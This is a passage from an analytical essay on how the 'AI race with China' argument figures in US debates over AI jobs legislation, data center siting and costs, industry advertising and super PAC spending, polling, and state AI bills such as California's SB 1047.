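The bill would turn the honesty that Amodei called a duty into a legal requirement, and extend it from the companies that make AI to the large employers that use it. It wouldn't forbid any layoffs or delay any use of AI.

Journalists and lawyers saw a possible conflict between the bill and the administration's policy. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) contrasted the senators' concern with the administration's view of AI as key to American competitiveness. Urwin's *Is AI Actually Killing Jobs?* (2025) suggested that the bill could clash with President Trump's agenda. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) made a similar point about his executive order, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. These sources comment on a potential conflict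 but don't show opponents using China to argue against the bill.

According to Print & Promo Marketing, experts make the more specific objection that vague corporate language and unclear definitions could make the law hard to enforce. If a company buys an AI system for customer service, loses some business and then lays off 100 people, it can plausibly blame the software for all of the layoffs or for none. Congress would need to write a definition that companies would apply consistently, and competition with China has no bearing on that.

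The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day the senators introduced it. Most bills never leave committee, usually for lack of time or interest, so if this one stalled there, that wouldn't be evidence that the race argument had stopped it. An administration that wants the country to lead in adopting AI would have its own use for the reports, because they would show which employers had started using AI and what had happened to their staff.

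## Data centers, electricity bills and local consent

People who live near a planned data center want to know who will pay for the new power plants and lines, how much water the site will use, what tax breaks it will get, and whether they can refuse it. Developers and their allies bring China into these disputes in two ways. One is to argue that the country needs the site to win the AI race, which is a reason to build it. The other is to accuse the site's opponents of serving China, which does not answer their questions.

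### The Stratos Project in Utah

On April 24, 2026, Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the show *Shark Tank*, asked a Utah state board to support a data center campus on 40,000 acres of Box Elder County. "We're in a race with (China)," he told the board, according to Deseret News (2026), and he complained that permits were hard to get. The Stratos Project, as the plan was called, included up to 7.5 gigawatts of power generation, compared with the roughly 4 gigawatts the whole state uses.

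The board belongs to the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that promotes development with a military element. The board approved the plan unanimously, but the county commission also had to agree. Two residents said they had learned of the project about two weeks before the commission's vote, according to WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*. *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that at a packed meeting on May 4, protesters shouted "Shame!" and the commissioners left the room and voted online to let the project proceed. In the official announcement, which Utah Business (2026) published, O'Leary said China was adding power and data centers "at an unprecedented pace" and that "we can't be idle."

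In its *FAQ on Stratos Project*, the Utah Governor's Office promises that the campus will generate all its own power, that it won't raise residents' bills, and that the developer will pay for all public infrastructure in the project area. If the campus stays off the grid, that is a good answer to the question about bills, and it doesn't depend on the race with China.

The governor's office compares the campus's continuing water demand to that of a large office complex, because the cooling system reuses its water. But KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* puts the project's use at perhaps 1,000 acre-feet a year, or about 3.4 million liters a day. By a comparison in Deseret News, that is as much as 11,000 households use. It is still very little for a site this size. A typical 100-megawatt data center uses about 2 million liters a day, and at that rate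 7.5 gigawatts of data centers would use 150 million. The developer can fairly claim to save nearly 98 percent of that water, though the remaining use is enough to give a rancher in a dry valley fair reason to worry.

MIDA agreed to rebate all the personal property tax on the data centers' equipment, such as servers, and to return 80 percent of the real property tax to the developers. It also cut the tax on the project's energy use from 6 percent to 0.5 percent. Deseret News reported that the reduced energy tax would still bring the county about $30 million a year in the first phase. The full rate would bring about $360 million on the same energy use, though the developer might have gone elsewhere rather than pay it.

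The stated reason for the energy tax cut was to let O'Leary's company "be competitive." A tax break can draw a data center away from Nevada, but that doesn't increase the United States' total computing power. Competition with China is therefore a much weaker reason for one state to outbid another than for the country to have enough data centers.

After the protests, O'Leary halved the site to 20,000 acres and set aside only half of that for building. Two county commissioners lost their primaries in June, as did Stuart Adams, the president of the state senate and chairman of MIDA's board. On December 2 the county banned data centers from its unincorporated areas if they need at least 10 megawatts of power or 10 acre-feet of water a year. The ban doesn't apply to Stratos. Lee Perry, one of the defeated commissioners, told KSL that he would have liked such a law years ago. Much of the county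 had no zoning when O'Leary's plans arrived, and Perry said this had left the commissioners little power to block the plans.

### From a national need to a local cost

Even if the country needs more computing power, it doesn't follow that Box Elder County should bear the cost of providing it. The country would also have to need this particular site, and there would have to be a reason for the neighbors to bear the cost instead of the company, its customers or taxpayers in general.

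O'Leary said he had looked all over the world and found only a handful of places that could support such a campus. The Utah site has open land and a large gas pipeline nearby, so he may be right that it is unusually suitable, but he was also planning a $70 billion data center development in Alberta, Canada.

The military argument is more specific. According to the governor's office, the undersecretary of the Air Force had asked MIDA to find places for independent energy and computing power. KUER's *Why ‘Utah National Security’ is a big data center talking point* (2026) describes O'Leary wearing a "Utah National Security" hat on television. The Air Force's request gives Utah a better reason to cooperate than that slogan does. But when O'Leary discussed who would use the site, he named the big cloud companies first, then the government and "maybe the Department of War." If most of the computing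 is commercial, the request justifies only a much smaller campus.

Even when the national need is real, American law treats payment separately. The government can take a farm to build an air base, but the Constitution requires it to pay the farmer. National need matters more to whether a town must consent. If every town could veto a power line that crossed it, nobody could build a long one, so a state sometimes has to overrule a town. A town that is overruled can still get early notice, a hearing and compensation.

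### OpenAI's requests and the federal permitting order

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for a "National Transmission Highway Act" to speed up power lines, fiber networks and gas pipelines. Lehane wrote that a transmission line can take 10 years or more because of the process of planning, permitting and paying, in which "parties must agree on which customers pay higher electrical bills" to cover construction. He wanted the government to streamline that process, but he didn't say which customers should pay.

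For households, the agreement matters because it determines who pays the cost of supplying the data center. A regulator could settle this equally quickly by charging the data center or by charging all other customers. The need for speed is therefore a reason to decide soon, but it doesn't favor either decision.

Lehane compared his proposal to the 1956 law that created the interstate highways. Under that law, the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost, largely out of taxes on fuel and tires, so drivers paid for most of the roads. If Congress followed the same principle for power lines, the companies that need them for data centers would pay a large share.

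OpenAI also proposed "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits. Lehane suggested that projects there might be excluded from the National Environmental Policy Act, for example through "a national security waiver given the global competition for AI leadership." The act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. Agencies already skip detailed study for some kinds of projects that normally have no significant effects, but a national security waiver would exempt a project because it was important, whatever its effects.

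A waiver is a poor remedy for slow reviews, because the government can set a deadline or hire more reviewers instead. A waiver also takes away the information a review would provide, so the neighbors may not learn what a gas plant will do to their air until it is running.

Lehane also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put some orders ahead of others, to get turbines and transformers to data centers sooner. Manufacturers can make only so many transformers, so other buyers would have to wait longer, possibly including utilities that need to replace one. That may be justified if the data center serves the military, but Lehane didn't limit the request to such sites or discuss whose orders would be delayed.

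On July 23, 2025, President Trump granted part of what OpenAI wanted by signing an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers large data centers, generally those adding more than 100 megawatts of demand, and the power plants and lines that serve them. The order directs agencies to make federal land available, offer financial support and create new exclusions from environmental review. Those exclusions are limited to actions that normally have no significant environmental effect, so they are narrower than the general waiver Lehane had suggested.

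State commissions set most household electric rates and local governments control most zoning, so the order can't settle who pays data centers' electricity costs or whether a town may refuse to host them. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* praises the order but warns that state moratoriums and "weaponized local zoning" will undo its effects.

### Charging large users for their own power

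A utility that builds a power line normally recovers the cost, plus a profit, through the rates its customers pay. If a state commission spreads the cost of a data center's connection over all customers, households pay part of it. They may pay more if the data center closes early or uses less power than the company predicted, because somebody still has to pay for the equipment.

A special tariff for large users can prevent much of this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft accepted one in Indiana in a settlement with a utility and consumer advocates, and the state commission approved it in February 2025. Under the tariff, a large new customer signs a contract for at least 12 years and pays for at least 80 percent of the capacity it reserves. If it reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses 300, it still pays for 800. Data center companies fought a stricter version in Ohio, but regulators approved it that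 July.

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centers require. OpenAI's submission a year earlier had not said who would pay. Having signed the pledge, the companies can't easily argue that paying these costs would lose the race with China. A tariff still protects households better than a pledge, because a regulator can enforce it.

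Neither arrangement covers every cost. When demand grows faster than supply, electricity prices rise for everyone on the grid, including people who live far from a data center. The company can limit the increase by adding enough new generation in time. O'Leary's plan to generate all the power on site would do this, but if the plant burns gas, it would pollute the neighbors' air.

Paying for the connection needn't slow a project down. In the invented example from earlier, a $10 billion data center needed a $60 million power line. If investors expect to earn 10 percent a year, each month the finished building stands idle costs them about $83 million, which is more than the cost of the line.

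### Delay and building elsewhere

That arithmetic also supports the developers' best reply. Delay hurts a developer even when it wins in the end, and a company that can't get an answer in one place may build in another. The Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* argues that making data centers harder to build "shifts" the future rather than freezing it, and that China gains.

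A project that leaves Utah won't go to China, however, if it depends on advanced chips that the United States won't sell there. It might go to Nevada, which would delay it by some months, or to Alberta, in which case the United States would also lose jobs, taxes and some control over the site. Those losses are real, but much smaller than losing the computing power to a rival.

The argument about the race with China is stronger when many towns refuse data centers. Each town can reasonably say that the country has room elsewhere, but that stops being true if every town refuses. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), at least 54 towns and counties had passed moratoriums on data centers by May 2026. Even so, Deseret News reported that about 700 large data centers were under construction, with 75 gigawatts of planned power due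 by 2028. Stratos at its full size would add another tenth to that power. American companies also start with several times China's computing power, so one county's refusal wouldn't decide the race.

Supporters of Stratos point to how fast China builds. Walker writes in *Utah can win this race* (2026) that China added 400 gigawatts of power in two years and that most of it powers AI data centers. The second claim can't be right. China's AI chips, equivalent to about 2 million Nvidia H100s, would need roughly 3 gigawatts with cooling if they were as efficient as H100s, and less than 10 if they used three times as much power. China's speed is still a good reason to build American power plants faster, since a shortage of electricity could eventually leave chips idle.

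Walker also concedes that the rollout of Stratos "was a mess," and a better one might have saved time. Some places want data centers. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the country's highest concentrations of them, officials say the revenue has helped pay for public services and let them lower the property tax rate. A developer in a hurry could look for a county that wants a similar deal and publish the terms before the vote. O'Leary instead got his approval within weeks, and by autumn the project was the subject of three lawsuits, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*.

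### Claims that opponents serve China

In May 2026 O'Leary said on television that two Utah organizations, Alliance for a Better Utah and Elevate Strategies, were "cells" through which the Chinese Communist Party was working against his project. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that the alliance's tax documents showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in earlier years. On June 25 O'Leary wrote that he had "no evidence" that China funded either group. Fox News corrected the record, and Utah state senator Todd Weiler retracted his own remarks, saying "I was duped," according to KSL NewsRadio. The two groups and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox for defamation in July. O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab," and Fox said it would fight the suit.

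O'Leary's retraction doesn't settle the broader claim. Transformer reported that Doug Kelly, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said Chinese propaganda was "running a co-ordinated push to convince Americans to stop building data centers." *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that he had made a similar claim based on an article about Chinese state media. In October 2025, the state broadcaster CGTN did blame data centers for higher American energy prices, and *China Daily* ran a similar story the following March. But WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* points out that American outlets have published many stories on the subject. Open reporting by Chinese state media is weak evidence of a coordinated campaign, and its existence doesn't show that the reporting changed Americans' minds.

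The evidence of covert activity is better. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run by a private Chinese technology firm with provincial governments as clients. The operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons about data centers and rising electricity costs. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that the social network X said in August it had found 200,000 accounts in suspected Chinese influence operations, and that 200 of those accounts had posted about American AI and energy policy.

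China also has a record of doing this. In 2022 a pro-China network used fake accounts to attack an Australian company's plan for a rare earths plant in Texas. China dominated the rare earths market at the time. Someone in Beijing has probably thought of trying the same thing with data centers.

The operations seem to have achieved very little. OpenAI found no evidence that the data center campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity, and it appeared to draw little response from real users. OpenAI needs data centers and might have gained from reporting a bigger threat, so its finding is fairly credible. The 200 accounts on X were a tenth of 1 percent of those it identified. Graphika, a company that analyzes social media, told WIRED that Americans were leading the online opposition. It found no large foreign operation but noted a network of accounts with AI-generated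 faces and some Facebook pages with administrators in Bangladesh, which may exist only to make money. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much," but he couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which favors building more computing infrastructure, makes the fullest case for foreign influence by tracing funding. It describes American nonprofits financed by Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai whose network promotes Chinese government positions, according to a *New York Times* investigation. Some of those nonprofits campaign against data centers. The institute also traces donations to environmental groups that want a national moratorium, but that money came from Swiss and British billionaires, not from China. It also cites the fact that a moratorium bill reached Congress 107 days after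 a coalition asked for one, though successful lobbying could also explain that timing. The institute leaves open whether the groups formally coordinate.

In a more concrete case, a chapter of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a Marxist-Leninist group with links to China, helped a local coalition block a data center near Atlanta, Georgia, according to *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center* (Catenacci, 2026). Even Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that fringe groups connected to Singham's network have helped stop data centers in one or two places. Their help may have mattered, but it doesn't show that Beijing chose the targets or that the residents who joined them were wrong about noise and energy bills.

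Gallup found in 2026 that 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities. A few groups and some little-read accounts cannot explain opposition on that scale. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) calls the movement "real and organic," which is largely right, but it dismisses any suggestion of foreign involvement too quickly.

If China were behind a campaign against a data center, residents would have good reason to check the campaign's claims before believing them, but the data center would use the same amount of power. OpenAI found covert accounts that linked to legitimate news stories about electricity prices, and the stories were just as accurate when a Chinese contractor shared them. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, treated China's possible role and energy costs as separate matters when he asked the Justice Department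 to investigate. In the letter, which his office published, he acknowledged that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and called for rules to protect communities.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute proposes that advocacy groups disclose their foreign funding so that residents can see who is trying to persuade them. The proposal is sensible, but it would be fairer if it covered domestic funding too. People who hear from the American Edge Project that China wants them to oppose a data center would probably like to know that Meta, which builds data centers, helps pay for the message.

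## Advertising, election money and public opinion

The technology industry also takes the race argument to voters. The American Edge Project, the advocacy group that blamed Chinese propaganda for opposition to data centers, has used Meta's money to run ads making this argument. Between December 2019 and October 2020, the group received only one donation, of $4 million. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* inferred that it came from Facebook, now Meta, because a Facebook spokesperson had said the company was contributing. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* puts Meta's total for the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years at $38 million. American Edge took in another $47.5 million the following year and didn't have to disclose the donors.

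From February to June 2024, American Edge spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads about AI. Between 6 and 7.5 million people saw them, at a cost of two or three cents per person. The ads warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States, and one called AI regulation "pro-China legislation." Many asked people to send their representatives a letter opposing "anti-innovation legislation," but Transformer found that the ads didn't specify which bills they meant. Voters therefore couldn't judge how much the bills would delay AI developers. The letter's main evidence was that China was extending its lead in AI patent filings, but patents are a poor measure of who is ahead, since American developers had the best models at the time.

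In May 2025 the group spent at least $1 million on a television ad called "Values," which began, "America is in a race with China." Axios (2025) quotes the ad's claim that the country that dominates "both open- and closed-source artificial intelligence will define the future." The mention of open-source AI is the only hint of a policy. Meta was then asking the government to promote open models and not to restrict their export, but a viewer who didn't know that Meta funded the group would probably have missed the connection.

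Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, the industry's largest election fund. In October 2025 it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, mainly to argue for federal instead of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). By May 2026, Capelouto notes, WIRED had reported that a group backed by technology figures was paying influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* links the influencers to Build American AI and reports that the campaign encouraged them to talk about risks to American jobs, data privacy and national security.

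Americans already worry about what their own companies' AI will do to jobs and privacy. A bookkeeper who watches a video about Chinese AI taking American jobs doesn't learn what an American company owes her if its software replaces her. The warning about privacy could be more useful to her, because she may be choosing between an American chatbot and a Chinese one. But even if she learned that Build American AI had paid for the video, she couldn't look up who funded the group, because it doesn't have to disclose its donors.

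The Innovation Council doesn't disclose its donors either. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, started a $100 million campaign through the council to promote the president's AI agenda during the midterms. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* lists surpassing China among the campaign's themes, along with opposition to state safety laws and support for faster data center construction.

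Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, told Capelouto that if everything becomes a national security issue involving China, nothing does. Her warning should worry people who think the race argument is sound, because voters who have heard that argument used against every AI bill may not listen when China really is the danger.

### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of the candidates. It began in August 2025 and advocates light regulation of AI under a single national law that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes it as modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked unfriendly ones. Leading the Future funds Think Big, which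 supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In October 2026 the network added a committee for candidates who favor data centers.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million, by Citation Needed's count.

Estimates of how much the network raised vary widely. The network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, puts the gifts from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders at $125 million. Citation Needed counts only $80.8 million for the network's super PACs, including $75.1 million raised by Leading the Future itself. The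 $75.1 million figure fits the committee's accounts best, since Koltai found that it had paid out about $52 million shortly before the election, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it finished with just over $20 million.

The network's largest expense was $8.2 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, in a June 2026 Democratic primary for Congress. Public First, a rival network that favors stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat is weak evidence that voters disliked regulation.

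Many of the election ads didn't mention AI, so they couldn't have made the race argument. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. Leading the Future funded both a Utah ad that recommended the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas ad that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior." The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, had collected more than 175 ads for federal and state candidates by August, and its researchers also found that most didn't discuss AI, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

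The election money may still help the race argument indirectly, by electing legislators who already accept it or by making others afraid to oppose the industry. But the election results are poor evidence of what voters think of that argument.

The results also disappointed the industry. Leading the Future spent the most in the general election on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. By Citation Needed's count, the network spent $5.2 million supporting her. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan reports that in the closest races, most of the Republicans supported by either AI network lost, and that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

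Leading the Future did much better in the primaries. According to a news article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted, 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still waiting for theirs. But a group can win often by backing likely winners, and in the general election Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that the AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races.

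### Money for stronger safeguards

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, and a good part of it came from supporters of regulation. The nonprofit Public First Action, which funds the Public First super PACs, said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given it $40 million by the election. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, but this may make little practical difference, because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on other work and other donors' money on elections. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of the super PACs.

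Public First's Democratic committee made $18.49 million in independent expenditures, including $15.03 million to support Bores, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The network also has a Republican committee and, like its rival, paid for ads that seemed friendly to Trump in some places and critical of him in others. The ads did not mention AI.

Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would benefit its own business. That is possible, and voters should know who is paying on both sides. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by technology workers, also wants strong safety rules, but it had less than $400,000 in July, compared with about $31 million for Leading the Future, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

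### Wanting the lead and wanting rules

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, though the size of the majority depends on how pollsters ask. For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, and asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing" AI. Forty-three percent called it extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Fifty-four percent of Republicans chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30.

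*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 people that RAND, a research institute, ran on its own initiative in the spring of 2025. RAND asked how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. Concern about China becoming the world leader was almost as high.

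The RAND and Pew surveys may have found much the same opinion, even though RAND reported 72 percent and Pew 43 percent. Pew's total rises to 77 percent if "somewhat important" answers count too. RAND took its result as a "resounding yes" to the question of whether the public considers AI a contest that the country must win. That goes too far, because neither survey asked what people would give up for the lead. A respondent could give a 10 to American leadership and also to safe products, affordable electricity and keeping her job.

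Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans think China is more advanced in developing AI, while 12 percent think the United States is. Another 18 percent consider them about equal, and 33 percent aren't sure. Tests of models and estimates of computing power suggest that the United States is ahead. People who think America has already lost its lead might be more anxious about regulation, but a warning that a law would end that lead makes little sense to them.

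*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on two surveys of registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority of the 2,702 voters surveyed from April 3 to 7, 2026, preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. A majority of the 2,299 surveyed from March 23 to 28, 2025, preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Swartz doesn't give the full wording of either question or the percentages, so readers can't tell whether the majorities were narrow.

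Change Research also surveyed 1,741 voters from February 5 to 18, 2026, but Swartz reports no question about China from that survey. Seventy percent expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and more of them expected the change to be bad than good.

People can consistently want both an American lead in AI and stricter rules. In the 2025 Change Research survey, a majority also supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Suppose 77 percent of people think it at least somewhat important to lead, as in Pew's survey, and 51 percent would risk the lead for stricter rules. Those figures add up to 128 percent, so at least 28 percent of people hold both views. They may value the lead but value safety more, or they may doubt that the rules would reduce it much. A voter who expects a testing law to delay American companies by three days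 can support it and still want to beat China.

The wording of the choice could also affect the result. In 2025, Change Research found majority support for stricter rules in every party group when the stated downside was less competitive American companies. For the 2026 survey, where the downside was losing the lead over China, Swartz writes only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, which could mean less than half. Naming China may have made some Republicans more cautious. But the surveys were a year apart and the rest of the question may also have changed, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of naming China.

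Sponsors can influence a poll's result through the questions they choose and the answers they publish. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants stronger protection for artists, commissioned a poll in which AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. Jones (2026) reported the poll on March 6 in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. The results show which ideas are more popular, but not which one people would give up. The article omits the sample size, survey dates, percentages and questions, so the poll deserves little weight.

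An older poll shows how much a question's wording can favor its sponsor's position. In late June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates caution in AI development, surveyed 1,040 Americans. According to TIME, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries over moving at top speed to become "the first country to get extremely powerful AI." The first option offers protection from terrorists, and the second sounds slightly alarming even to someone who wants to beat China. An industry group could probably get a very different answer by asking whether Washington should let red tape give China the lead in AI.

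A fairer poll would name a rule and the delay it would likely cause. For example, the government could require tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. Pollsters could ask people whether they would support that rule if it delayed American models by three days, and then whether they would support it if the delay were three months. Many people might change their answer, and legislators would learn how much delay the public would accept.

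### Testing whether the argument persuades

Even a fair poll only measures what people think when they answer. To find out whether an argument changes their minds, researchers can run an experiment in which they randomly choose who hears it and then compare the groups. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an experiment of this kind in 2019, well before ChatGPT. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

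- An article that quoted a senior national security official and argued for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
- An article that quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- An article that gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

The researchers asked everyone whether they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

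People weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the answers was only -0.05, so a person's view on one barely predicted their view on the other. The articles mostly had little effect, but the one that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The article with Hawking's words also warned of catastrophic war, so the warning alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Musk's name or the rest of the wording may have mattered.

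The article about staying ahead of China did little to change opinions, but everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had already learned that an arms race was beginning. The researchers therefore measured the effect of one more message about the race, not the effect of mentioning a race at all. They also asked about military spending and cooperation with China, not about safety laws or copyright, and someone could want a larger military AI budget and still think that OpenAI should pay authors.

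Neither this experiment nor the polls measured how much hearing the race argument changes a person's support for a domestic AI law. A direct test would describe the same law to three randomly chosen groups. The first would read only the description, the second would also read that the law could help China take the lead, and the third would read that warning along with an estimate of the delay the law would cause. If support were lower in the second group than in the first, the argument would be persuasive. If an estimate of a few days brought support in the third group back up, much of the argument's effect would depend on not mentioning how short the delay is.

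## What the argument has done to legislation

A politician can repeat the race argument without acting on it, and a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to China. Good evidence that the argument influenced a decision would have four parts:

1. Someone used the argument for or against that particular measure.
2. The people who made the decision repeated it, preferably in private as well as in public.
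3. The outcome moved in the direction the argument favors.
4. Other explanations fit the events less well.

The effect of warnings about China is especially hard to establish in Congress. In a 2024 statement from his office, California state senator Scott Wiener complained of Congress's "continuing paralysis around regulating the tech industry." If inaction is normal, a bill's failure is weak evidence that such a warning had any effect.

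### California's SB 1047

Wiener made that complaint because Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's bill on the dangers of the largest AI models. The bill would have required developers and the companies that sold them computing power for training to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. A website with funding from Andreessen Horowitz had warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

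Other opponents worried about California. Jennifer Barrera, head of the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill would have put "California's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk." That concern is separate from the race with China, because if a startup moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses jobs and tax revenue, but the United States loses almost nothing to China.

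In his veto message, Newsom (2024) never mentioned China. He criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and said it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions while ignoring whether anyone used it for critical decisions. He worried about curtailing innovation, but he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications.

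Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 may not be his only ones. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, so his objection to such thresholds can't fully explain the veto. The two measures differ more in what they demand. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies and report incidents, which is a much lighter burden on California's companies. Concern about the burden of SB 1047 explains the veto better than China does. Opponents of the bill made the race argument and got the result they wanted, but nothing in Newsom's veto message links his decision to that argument.

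### The ten-year moratorium

The race argument was much more prominent in 2025, when Republicans tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it.

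Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to pass the moratorium in the Senate. According to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), he argued that it would help small businesses and was needed to keep the United States ahead in a global race for AI dominance. He also said it would preserve states' rights to protect consumers and content creators.

Many Republicans weren't convinced. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains that the Senate version tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband money. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their states already had valuable AI rules and objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she hadn't noticed the moratorium when she voted for the bill. According to MeriTalk, she called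 the moratorium "a pause for 10 years in federalism" and threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the ban still in it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that the ban would undermine state laws on consumer privacy and children's online safety. The law blog Inside Privacy reported that she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. Critics pointed out that the ban could still have applied to any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. By then, the opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

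That margin makes Cruz look more isolated than he was. He voted to remove the measure himself once the deal had collapsed, and the only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, opposed the whole budget bill, according to PBS. If Blackburn had accepted the five-year version, the vote might have been close. Still, the White House, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee and some of the country's richest companies supported the race argument, but it didn't overcome concern about children and states' rights.

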